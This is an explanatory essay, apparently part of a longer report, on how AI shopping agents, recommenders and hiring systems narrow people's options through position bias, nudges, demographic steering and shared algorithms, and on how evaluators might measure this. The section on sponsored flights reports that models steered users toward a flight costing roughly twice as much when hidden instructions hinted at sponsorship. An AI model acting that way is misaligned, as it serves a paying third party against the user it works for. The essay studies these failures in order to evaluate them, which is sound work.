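The pattern looks like choice overload in people, but Bansal and colleagues suggest a different mechanism. Conversations with unsuitable businesses add to the text an agent has to process and make it more likely that a poor offer arrives first, and agents tend to accept early offers. Across the models tested, which also included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some smaller open models, agents chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Taking the first of several equal offers doesn't hurt the customer, so these rates alone don't prove harm. But they do mean that a better offer would probably lose if it came late.

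The researchers also tested the choice separately from the search by giving each agent the three best-matching businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total in this test but did noticeably worse with ordinary search. This means many of their losses came from finding and filtering businesses rather than from the final choice.

### Position, price and ratings

A product's position on the page can decide whether an agent buys it, even when every product is shown. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and labels, then estimated how much each affected the choice. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

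All three favoured the top row but differed on columns. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. The paper's estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left one 37% of the time and each of the last three in the bottom row about 4% of the time. Without any position effect, it would pick each one 12.5% of the time.

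Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Replacing the page with a plain list of product data also made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on how the agents read images.

The agents also made some plain errors. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical alternatives, GPT-4.1 chose a different one about 15% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 29% of the time. Larger differences in price or rating led to fewer errors.

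The agents never bought some of the staplers, including the Amazon Basics one. This is weaker evidence of a lost option than it seems, because the agents' instructions described the shopper only as a typical person. An agent choosing for the same typical person every time has little reason to buy eight different staplers. To test whether a stapler is out of reach, an evaluator would have to describe shoppers for whom it is the best choice and see whether the agent then buys it.

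*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people. Its system, ABxLab, changes a web page before the agent sees it. Each agent looked at two similar products in separate tabs and put one in the cart. Some products had an added nudge, such as a line claiming the product was a best seller. The researchers tested 17 models, and 30 people made 50 choices each from the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for four of the models and for people.

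| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

Cherep and colleagues describe all of these effects as biases, but preferring a cheaper or better-rated product is often sensible, particularly when an agent has no other information about the shopper. The order effects are much clearer evidence of error. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, almost always chose whichever product it was shown first, effectively excluding the second.

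The nudges are harder to judge. The one with the largest effect, a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter, would be useful information if it were true, but the researchers added it at random. When two products had the same price and rating, a nudge raised GPT-5's chance of choosing the nudged product by 53 percentage points.

When the agents learned that a user was on a tight budget, they chose mainly on price and gave other features much less weight. They also responded to small differences in price or rating almost as strongly as to large ones. A renter who mentions a tight budget once might therefore never hear about a much better home that costs £5 more.

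Newer models have replaced all of these, and current agents may well compare products more carefully. GPT-5 showed almost no order effect when the two products had equal ratings. But an update can change the direction of a bias without removing it. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top row. Evaluators should therefore repeat these tests for each new version.

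### Films, books and podcasts chosen by agents

One purchase shows little about the range of things an agent would choose for someone over a year. To measure that range, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, looked at many choices per person and measured how distinctive and how diverse each set was. A set is distinctive if it consists of less popular items, and diverse if the items differ from one another.

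The first study used old data from 1,000 American Facebook users. For each user, the researchers arranged 100 pages the user followed into 50 pairs and had GPT-4o pick one page from each pair. They gave a generic agent no information about the user, and gave a personalised agent the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts.

The baseline was a random pick from each pair. The user had already chosen both pages, so random picks are a fair sample of that user's tastes. An agent that favored no kind of page would match the random picks on average. The design can't detect pages the user would have liked but never found.

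Both agents favoured more popular pages, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one. Both also covered topics less evenly, especially the personalised agent (0.31 below the baseline, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent). These effects are small. The researchers had to drop about 8,000 of the 50,000 pairs because at least one agent, usually the generic one, hadn't clearly named a page.

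In the second study, 348 people browsed 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked 10 to 15 of each. GPT-5 mini then picked the same number from the same catalogues. This study used two baselines, the participants' own choices and random picks from the whole catalogue. The random picks show roughly how varied a set would be if nobody's taste affected it. People's own choices were less distinctive and less diverse than the random picks, so an agent could fall below the random baseline without narrowing what people would have chosen. The table therefore compares the agent with people, in standard deviations.

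| Agent | Distinctiveness | Spread across genres | Difference between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, picking everything at once | −1.42 | +0.25 | +0.26 |
| Personalised from ChatGPT history, picking everything at once | +0.48 | About 0 | −0.17 |
| Personalised from the person's own picks, choosing one item at a time | +0.32 | −1.36 | −0.93 |

The generic agent chose far more popular items than people did, though from a slightly wider range. The agent that used people's ChatGPT history chose less common items than they did, but its choices resembled one another more. Matz and colleagues call this measure of resemblance psychological diversity. In the second study, they calculated it by comparing the text of the items' descriptions, so it really measures how similar the plots and subjects are.

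The narrowest picks came from the agent that added one item at a time to a list of things the person had already chosen. The comparison slightly disadvantages this agent because it couldn't pick those items again. Still, a real service that learned from each purchase before making the next would work much like this.

By contrast, when participants chose for themselves, the order of the catalogue (random, generic or personalised) made almost no difference to how distinctive or diverse their choices were. All 150 items remained in view, and people evidently looked past the first few, which they could not do when the agent chose for them.

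People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual picks, which the averages don't show. The main exception was the agent that had seen their choices in the same domain, particularly when it picked everything at once. These measures also don't show whether people would have enjoyed the agents' picks, and someone who wants ten similar thrillers loses nothing if an agent finds them.

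### The alignment paradox

In their model of AI shopping, Guo and colleagues find that an assistant's accurate shortlist leaves some shoppers worse off, a result they call the alignment paradox. An agent that makes the choice itself avoids the mistake behind this result, but it can leave the same shoppers worse off for a different reason.

The model assumes that people overweight whichever attribute differs more, in proportion, between the two products they are comparing. If that is price, they value a product at:

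δ × θ × quality − price

Here θ is what a point of quality is worth to the shopper, and δ is a number below 1 that shrinks θ. The product's true value to the shopper does not include δ.

Suppose products A, B and C have qualities of 20, 12 and 10, shoppers value a point of quality at anything from $0 to $10, and δ is 0.65. A platform normally sells only A and C. Sellers set their prices knowing how people will choose, so the prices change with the type of software. The table is for a shopper who values quality at $4.50 a point.

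| Who chooses | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Shopper gets | True value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper, from A and C | $37.14 | Not shown | $9.29 | A | $52.86 |
| Shopper, from the assistant's shortlist of A and B | $27.66 | $3.32 | $1.38 | B | $50.68 |
| Agent, from all three | $42.55 | $5.11 | $2.13 | B | $48.89 |

With the assistant, A would be worth $62.34 to this shopper ($90 − $27.66), easily the best buy. But the price gap stands out, so the shopper treats A as worth $30.84 (0.65 × $90 − $27.66) and B as worth $31.78 (0.65 × $54 − $3.32). The shopper therefore chooses B by a narrow margin and ends up $2.18 worse off than before the assistant existed.

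The agent doesn't overweight price, so it picks the best product at the prices it finds. But sellers know that the agent gives quality its full weight, so the seller of A now charges $5.41 more than it did without AI. B is the right choice at these prices, yet the shopper is $3.97 worse off than at the start.

This shopper isn't typical. Across all shoppers in the example, total consumer surplus rises by about 14% with the assistant and by just under 1% with the agent. Guo and colleagues prove that when the platform sells A and C, the assistant raises total consumer surplus whenever the model has stable prices, while the agent raises it only if B is good enough. The model assumes that the agent knows exactly what each shopper values, but the experiments with real AI models give little reason to expect this.

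### Sponsored flights

Software can also favour an option because someone has paid for it. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Wu and others in which most leading language models recommended a sponsored flight costing roughly twice as much as the alternative when their hidden instructions gently hinted at the sponsorship. Maier and colleagues repeated the test on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53.0%.

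They then had the user first ask for a neutral comparison table. The rate fell to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI models, probably because a table puts both prices side by side, which makes the expensive flight hard to justify. Asking for a table takes almost no effort, but a user who just tells an agent to book a flight gets no protection unless the developer makes the agent draw up the comparison before every purchase and log it.

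### Showing the rejected alternatives

If a table can improve the software's choice, a short list of rejected options might help people check that choice. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) describe a teacher who asks an agent for the price of an aquarium trip for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent finds a real price, the teacher checks it against the website, and the agent buys the tickets. At the door the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The log would have contained no error for the teacher to find, but a line showing the price for out-of-state visitors would have revealed the assumption.

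Their experiment concerned data analysis instead of shopping. Forty-eight people with some knowledge of statistics stated their beliefs about a question, saw results they understood to come from an AI, and stated their beliefs again. In one condition they saw a single defensible analysis, and in the other, three or nine that reached different answers. People who saw only one shifted their beliefs further toward its answer. They also rarely thought of specific alternatives on their own.

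The single analysis was always the most extreme of the nine, so the test shows what can happen in a bad case. Most of the benefits of offering alternatives were smaller with nine analyses than with three, and so were most of the drawbacks, such as extra mental effort.

This suggests that a shopping agent should show about three rejected options. If the agent can pick which three, it could make its choice look good by showing poor ones. A fixed rule would prevent this, for example by requiring the agent to show the cheapest option that meets the stated requirements, the runner-up, and the option most different from the one chosen.

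*Who Are We Recommending To?*, a Spotify position paper (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), proposes recording how often users override an agent. A low rate could mean that the agent chooses well, or that users see no alternatives and so have little reason to object. A better test would randomly show some users only the agent's choice and others the choice plus three options the agent rejected. In some trials, the researchers would secretly replace the agent's choice with a worse one. Showing the rejected options helps if users who see them override more of the worse choices without overriding more of the good ones.

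### Measuring regret

Abdollahpouri and colleagues also propose measuring regret, which is how far an agent's choice falls short of the available alternatives:

regret = score of the best available option − score of the chosen option

For the renter who cares about price, the shared house scores 9 and the agent chose a studio that scores 4, so the regret is 5. From the log, we can trace four of those points to the search, which never found the shared house, and one to the agent leaving s1 out of its final comparison. The final choice added no regret, since s3 was the better of the two homes compared. A developer who worked only on the agent's final decision would therefore not reduce the regret in this case.

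If the renter hasn't said what matters, the evaluator can calculate regret for each preference the renter might have. The same studio has a regret of 2 for a commuter and 6 for someone who wants space.

Regret depends on which options the evaluator counts as available. If the evaluator counts only the options the agent found, the renter's regret falls from 5 to 1, and an agent could improve its score by searching less. For the kettle, the regret is £8 if the blocked shops count and zero if they don't.

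How well a shopper does also depends on prices, which agents may affect. In the example of the alignment paradox, the shopper's regret is $11.66 with the assistant and zero with the agent, yet the shopper does better with the assistant. A test of one agent at current prices can't detect how agents affect prices. An evaluator would need to compare prices before and after many shoppers started using agents, or between markets with different levels of agent use.

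Regret is zero if the agent picks the best home, even if every other landlord then turns the renter away. To capture this loss of options, which empowerment measures, the evaluator should also report how many of the rejected homes the renter could still take, and until when.

Some choices have no score to compare. Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that an agent can check a battery's voltage but can't verify that a novel will move its reader. For novels and films, an evaluator could give people the agent's pick and one it rejected, without saying which is which, and ask them to rate both afterward. If people often prefer the rejected one, the agent is leaving out things they would have liked.

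## Finding out who loses options

An average can hide people who end up with nothing, like the French job seekers who got no recommendations. Suppose the same people apply to three employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, 12.5% of applicants get three rejections (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If all three use the same screening system, it rejects the same half each time, so 50% get three rejections.

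| Acceptances | Three independent decisions | One shared screening system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An evaluator should report the whole distribution of options across people, especially the share with none or only one. Getting a first option usually matters far more to someone than getting a fourth.

Combining many decisions can also hide differences between groups. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used algorithms from pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. US guidelines treat a hiring process as suspect if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant.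 Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. But about 11% of positions failed it for Black applicants, and 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

In *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) found a similar problem with advice. They took real questions about education, jobs, money and health from online forums and submitted each one as if from a man and as if from a woman. The amount of information in the answers didn't differ significantly within any subject. For most individual questions, however, one gender got a substantially better answer. These differences largely cancelled out across questions, but a woman who asks only one question may still get the worse answer. Some of the differences may be ordinary variation between repeated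 answers to the same question.

### Changing one trait at a time

A paired test compares how a system treats two people who differ in only one trait. Fair housing investigators in the US have long sent estate agents pairs of buyers with similar backgrounds and needs who differ in a trait such as race, then compared what the agents recommended. Paired tests are much easier to run on software, because a researcher can send the same request thousands of times and change one word.

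The request can state the trait or imply it. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested hiring decisions using names to imply race and gender, and a graduation year to imply age. Stating the trait makes the cause of any difference clearer, but implying it is closer to how most people use these systems.

In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to act as an estate agent and recommend five ZIP codes to a homebuyer in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. The prompts either described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or White or didn't mention race. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Grok 2.

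Each request came in three versions. The simplest gave only the buyer's race. Another added one of four sets of preferences, such as a quiet area with good schools for a family with small children. The longest also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities before recommending anything. The researchers ran every combination 20 times, producing 20,160 responses. They then checked whether a model recommended a ZIP code more often when more of the residents there shared the buyer's race.

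The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant correlation, and whether it was toward or away from areas where more residents shared the buyer's race.

| Buyer | City | Race only | With preferences | With inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Chicago | 1 toward | 2 toward | 2 toward |
| Black | Houston | 1 toward | 2 away | None |
| Black | Los Angeles | 3 toward | 2 toward | 2 toward |
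| Black | New York | 1 toward | 2 toward | 1 toward |
| Hispanic | Chicago | 1 toward | 1 toward | None |
| Hispanic | Houston | 1 away | 3 away | 3 away |
| Hispanic | Los Angeles | 2 toward | None | 1 toward |
| Hispanic | New York | 2 toward | 2 away | 1 away |
| White | Chicago | 2 toward | 1 toward, 1 away | 2 toward |
| White | Houston | 1 toward | 4 toward | 3 toward |
| White | Los Angeles | 2 toward | 2 toward | 3 toward |
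| White | New York | 1 toward | 3 toward | 2 toward |

Adding the buyer's preferences raised the number of significant correlations from 18 to 25, even though models might be expected to rely less on race once they know what the buyer wants. Most of the increase was for White buyers. The number for Hispanic buyers stayed at six, but the direction reversed in New York. Each column covers up to 84 tests, so chance alone would produce about four significant results. The overall pattern is therefore probably real, but a cell with only one model could easily be due to chance.

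Each of these correlations describes a single kind of buyer, so they are not quite a paired test. A model that recommended mostly White areas to everyone would appear to steer White buyers, despite treating all buyers alike. The correlations also seem to cover only ZIP codes that a model recommended at least once. The strongest correlation, 0.90 for Mistral and Black buyers in Los Angeles, has a significance level consistent with about eight ZIP codes, and Los Angeles has far more. The correlations probably leave out the areas a model never mentioned, which matter most for lost options.

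A direct comparison from Chicago is more convincing. For families that wanted good schools, parks and safety, GPT-4o and Claude recommended majority-Black areas on the South Side to Black buyers, and many of these areas scored poorly on an index of income, employment and similar measures. Hispanic buyers, White buyers and buyers of unstated race who made the same request mainly got areas on the North Side, which generally scored well. A limited budget and a short commute produced little steering outside Houston, perhaps because they leave a model less room to guess what the buyer would like.

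All seven models are now old and had no web access. Samad and colleagues also found that results from one city didn't carry over to another, so an evaluator should test a letting assistant in every city it serves.

### University advice by class and gender

*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested advice on master's degrees with 360 invented students, one for each combination of 40 nationalities, three genders and three levels of family wealth. Each student asked three small open models, ten times, for three universities where they had a good chance of acceptance. The researchers scored each university's reputation from 1 for first place in the QS world rankings to 0 for 1,200th place or lower.

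| Student's financial background | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Moderate | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Low | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

For Mistral, these averages correspond to about 44th place for students from wealthy backgrounds and 514th for those from poor ones. Nothing in the request suggested that the poorer students had worse grades.

The models also matched courses to students' interests less well for women than for men. Llama scored 0.69 for women and 0.79 for men, and Gemma scored 0.45 for women and 0.51 for men. Transgender students had the lowest scores with both models (0.63 with Llama and 0.35 with Gemma). Women and transgender students got many social policy courses even when the request mentioned a strong background in engineering.

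Shailya and colleagues also scored each university's accessibility by the distance between the capitals of the student's country and the university's country. This measure leaves out fees, visas and scholarships. The published scores also can't have come from the stated formula. Mistral's average score of 0.15 for wealthy students would require the capitals to be nearly 19,000 km apart on average, almost the other side of the world. The reputation scores are better evidence because they don't depend on this formula.

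### Steering or a response to need

People with different needs should sometimes get different lists. A student with little money may need lower fees, and conversion factors such as having a car affect which homes a renter can use. A difference in a paired test therefore justifies investigating but doesn't prove unfair treatment.

An evaluator can separate the effect of a person's trait from the effect of their need by stating the need outright. Suppose two assistants each recommend a top university to 60% of students from wealthy backgrounds and 20% of those from poor backgrounds. The evaluator repeats the test, this time telling both assistants that a scholarship covers all the student's costs.

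| Student's background | No budget stated | Scholarship stated, assistant 1 | Scholarship stated, assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Poor | 20% | 60% | 35% |

Assistant 1 was using background to guess the student's budget. The guess may still have made some students miss a place they could have afforded, but the assistant could avoid this by asking about money. Assistant 2 still treats the students differently when money is no obstacle, which is much harder to justify.

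The evaluator should also check whether the options that disappeared were out of reach. If a university offers full scholarships, leaving it off a poor student's list removes an option the student might have had. A better response to a tight budget would be to add affordable universities and explain how to get funding for the expensive ones.

Some differences reflect what people want rather than what they can afford. Some Black buyers want to live in a mostly Black area, and an assistant should help a buyer who asks for that, but the buyers in the housing study didn't ask. US fair housing law prohibits estate agents from steering buyers by race, and a preference that is common in a group is weak evidence about any one member. If the character of an area might matter, the assistant can ask every buyer the same question about it.

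### When everyone uses the same ranking

A paired test covers one system at a time, but people often encounter the same system at several companies. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that when companies share an algorithm, their decisions can get worse even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one available to both. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm to hire gets the candidate ranked second. If each uses its own, the second firm judges the candidates independently and may hire a good one whom the first firm ranked too low.

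Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60%. Under a standard model of ranking errors, the two hires are worth 2.483 in total if both firms use their own rankings and 2.472 if both use the shared one. Yet neither firm would want to switch back alone, because the expected value of its hire would fall from 1.236 to 1.229.

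The loss in this example is tiny and falls on the firms. Exactly two candidates get jobs in every case, so the result is not evidence that a shared algorithm excludes more people.

### Counting people who are rejected everywhere

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of exclusion across several decision-makers, which they call outcome homogenisation:

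homogenisation = share of people who fail everywhere ÷ (failure rate 1 × failure rate 2 × … )

The denominator is the share who would fail everywhere if the decisions were independent. For the three employers with a shared system, the measure is 0.5 ÷ 0.125 = 4, compared with 1 for independent decisions.

A report that gives the ratio should also give the share of applicants rejected by every employer. If three employers share a system that rejects 10% of applicants, the ratio is 100. If the system rejects 90%, the ratio is only 1.23, although nine times as many applicants are rejected by all three.

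In experiments with data on loans and US census records, models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. The two sets of models had almost identical error rates, so checking accuracy would have missed the difference. Building on the same large pretrained model had less consistent effects on this overlap in failures, known as homogenisation. Image classifiers built on a shared model showed less of it than those trained from scratch. Homogenisation was also higher when measured for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing groups can miss a person whom every system fails.

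In the pymetrics data on real applicants, 4% of those who applied to ten positions got no recommendation for any of them. At the average rejection rate of 41.8%, ten independent decisions would leave about 0.02% without one. This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but Bommasani, Bana and colleagues also found that more applicants were rejected from every position than expected by chance.

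They then ran every applicant through every pymetrics model. Each applicant had at least one model that would have recommended them, but they would have had to find the right position to apply for. To bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, applicants would have needed to apply to 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The average applicant in the data applied to 1.24 positions.

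Some applicants may be rejected by every employer even when the employers use different language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job description. About 20% of applicants got no interviews.

Bone and colleagues tested ten open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Each model read a vacancy and chose which of two applicants to interview. The raw models unanimously rejected 5.6% of applicants, and the finished models unanimously rejected 17.3%. Much of the extra agreement probably came from the finished models' better judgement of skills and qualifications, which employers would welcome. But the share rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. Post-training made the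 models 3.6% less likely to pick older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted this way.

### Whether a shared algorithm leaves more people out

Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of shared algorithms, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. Firms that share a ranking can't all hire the person at the top, so they move down the list until they fill their vacancies, and someone rejected by one firm can still be hired by another.

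The three-employer example seems to contradict this because it lets the number of jobs vary. If there are eight applicants and each employer accepts four, an average of seven people get at least one acceptance when the employers decide independently, and four do when they share a system. If every acceptance is a job offer and nobody can hold two jobs, independent decisions therefore fill three more jobs on average. But if each employer has one vacancy and keeps making offers until someone takes the job, three people get jobs and five don't under either system.

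The example still works if an acceptance is an interview. The employers hold 12 interviews in both cases, but one person can attend three of them, so the shared system leaves four people, rather than one, with no interview. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an interview is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job. They seem right about the final count of jobs, but a person with no interviews has had no chance to correct a mistake in the screening.

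Their argument also depends on scarcity. They accept that a shared ranking would exclude more people from film awards, because one actor can win them all. The same applies to bank accounts and online courses, where accepting one more person usually takes nothing from anyone else. Flats are more like jobs, since a flat that one renter can't get normally goes to another.

The distribution of options can change even when the number of jobs is fixed. In one model that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, a candidate who gets an offer under a shared ranking gets one from every firm and can choose their favourite. If firms rank candidates separately, the same number of people are left jobless, but those who find jobs have less choice. An evaluator who reported only the share of people without jobs would miss this difference.

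The systems may also exclude different people. Separate algorithms can keep rejecting the same people, as critics worry a shared algorithm will. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its first choice, so B gets no job despite ranking second on both lists. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B misses out again.

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that it is far from clear which arrangement is worse for any particular group. That is correct in theory, but the evidence on age suggests that separate language models can share a bias. If they do, using several gives older applicants little protection. Evaluators should report how many people have no options and who those people are.

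### Judging systems by their bottlenecks

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) suggests looking at points where a decision controls access to many later opportunities. It calls these points bottlenecks, following the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities (pervasiveness) and if failing to pass it comes closer to ruling someone out entirely (strictness).

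Suppose 100 landlords have homes to let, and a tenant-checking company gives some renters a failing score.

| How landlords use the score | Pervasiveness | Strictness | Homes a renter with a failing score could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 refuse anyone who fails | High | High | 10 |
| 90 use it only to choose between equal applicants | High | Low | Up to 100 |
| 5 refuse anyone who fails | Low | High | 95 |

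Jain and colleagues assess legitimacy separately. For the tenant check, this means asking whether the score predicts unpaid rent, and whether that justifies refusing someone a home. They argue that a severe bottleneck can need fixing even if it is legitimate, because an accurate score can still leave the same people with almost nowhere to live.

Having landlords use different algorithms is useful only if those algorithms give different people a chance. Ten that all reject the same renters don't help those renters. The framework therefore doesn't require every landlord to use a different algorithm. A single one could be acceptable if it excluded very few people and not always the same ones, for instance by using some randomness when its predictions are uncertain. Agents that choose similar films or books for everyone raise a milder version of the same issue.

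An evaluator could measure severity by recalculating each renter's feasible set without the tenant check. If 20 renters in 1,000 go from no homes to 30 each, the check is a severe bottleneck for those 20, even though it lowers the average by only 0.6 homes. Because the homes are scarce, the evaluator should also estimate who would lose them if those renters could apply.

A landlord can't tell which renters have lost options, because the landlord doesn't know what other landlords decided. Jain and colleagues therefore want regulators to collect decisions from across a whole sector. The pymetrics study was possible because each applicant had the same identification number at all 156 employers. Where no such records exist, an evaluator could recruit a panel of renters, ask them to log every application and refusal, and count how many had nowhere left to apply.
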